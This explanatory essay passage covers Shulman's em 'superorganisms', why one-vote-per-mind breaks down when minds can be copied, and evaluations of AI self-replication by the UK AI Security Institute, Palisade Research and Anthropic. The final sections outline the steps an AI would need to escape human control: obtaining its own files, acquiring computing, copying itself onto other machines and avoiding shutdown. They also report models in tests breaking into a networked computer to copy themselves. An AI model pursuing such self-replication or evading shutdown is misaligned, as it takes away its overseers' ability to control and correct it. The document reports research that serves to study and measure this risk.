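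### Groups of copies that act as one

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman argues that competition would favour superorganisms, his term for groups of related ems whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Worker bees give up having young and may die defending the hive. This behaviour can evolve because they share many genes with the queen's offspring. Copies of one em would share much more, including their memories and aims up to the moment of copying.

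Suppose a company has a saved copy of an accountant it trusts. Each Monday it starts a thousand copies, and each Friday it keeps their work and deletes them. None works long enough to grow bored, ask for a raise or drift from the original's aims. A mind that regarded deletion as death would be much harder to employ this way than one that cared mainly about what its fellow copies achieved.

Such a group would also trust its members more easily. A human government has to worry that its generals or police might turn against it, but a superorganism could fill both jobs with copies whose behaviour it had already tested. Shulman thinks this coordination could help solve global problems, but could also make it easier for a superorganism to override human values.

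The growth argument is stronger for superorganisms than for human groups, because their members don't change sides. Its main weakness here is that copies of the same person might not put the group first. Two copies of an ambitious man might both want to be in charge, and their identical personalities wouldn't help them agree. A superorganism would have to start from somebody who valued the group above any single copy, or alter its members until they did. Whoever made those alterations would have more influence over its values than the number of copies did.

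### One vote per mind

A growing human group can gain power through elections, but its children take about 18 years to reach voting age. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Shulman and Bostrom discuss why equal votes become unworkable when people can create new minds at will.

In a country with 100 million human voters that also gave each digital citizen a vote, a single digital citizen who could double her copies every hour would have a majority after 27 hours, if she had enough hardware. She could delete most of the copies after the election, so she would pay for them for only a day or two. Her opponents could do the same, and the election would then go to whoever could afford the most computing.

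If people could gain votes by copying themselves, a country could limit the number of copies, but it would need to control hardware very closely. It could also divide a person's vote among her copies, so that copying gained her no extra votes. But if a firm had made a million copies of her to do its work, each would have a millionth of a vote, even if they had since become quite different people. If most minds were created this way, they would have almost no say in how their society treated them. Making new copies wait before they could vote would give others time to react, but wouldn't stop a patient group from growing.

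A guaranteed income has the same problem, since anyone could create more recipients by copying minds. A society of copyable minds can promise every mind an equal share of votes or money only if it limits how many minds anyone may create. The authority that sets that limit would decide which groups could grow.

### Who decides how many copies run

So far, people decide which AI systems run and how many copies of each. They own the computers, pay for the electricity and choose which models to keep in service. To escape this control, an AI system would need to obtain its own files, find computers to run on, copy itself there and avoid being shut down.

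The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on simplified versions of these steps, such as buying computing from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that banks require. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the institute's 20 evaluations of self-replication skills. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

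Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping their access. In a real attempt, they would have to do all of this in sequence without anyone noticing. The UK AI Security Institute judged models unlikely to succeed outside a controlled setting, and it had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate without instructions.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) makes the stronger claim that AI systems had already copied themselves from start to finish in a test. Both findings can be true, because completing such a test is much easier than surviving on computers whose owners are trying to remove the AI system.

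Models have gotten further in newer tests. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that in 2026 the safety group Palisade Research told several models to break into another computer on a test network and copy themselves onto it, and some succeeded. The researchers had left weaknesses for the models to find. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who wasn't involved, said he knew of nobody who had done this outside a test. He added that large models are hard to hide, since sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would attract attention.

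Smaller models would be easier to hide and could run on cheaper devices. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published experiments with a range of models. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests that left out some security steps, while models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training) struggled to complete the process. But according to KSL's version of the story, Anthropic thinks small models may be only months away from being able to spread on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes.

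A model that spread this way would no longer depend on its makers for computing, but it wouldn't necessarily evolve. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without variation, so there are no differences for selection to act on. A model that made only exact copies of itself wouldn't evolve either until it, or somebody else, began to alter them.
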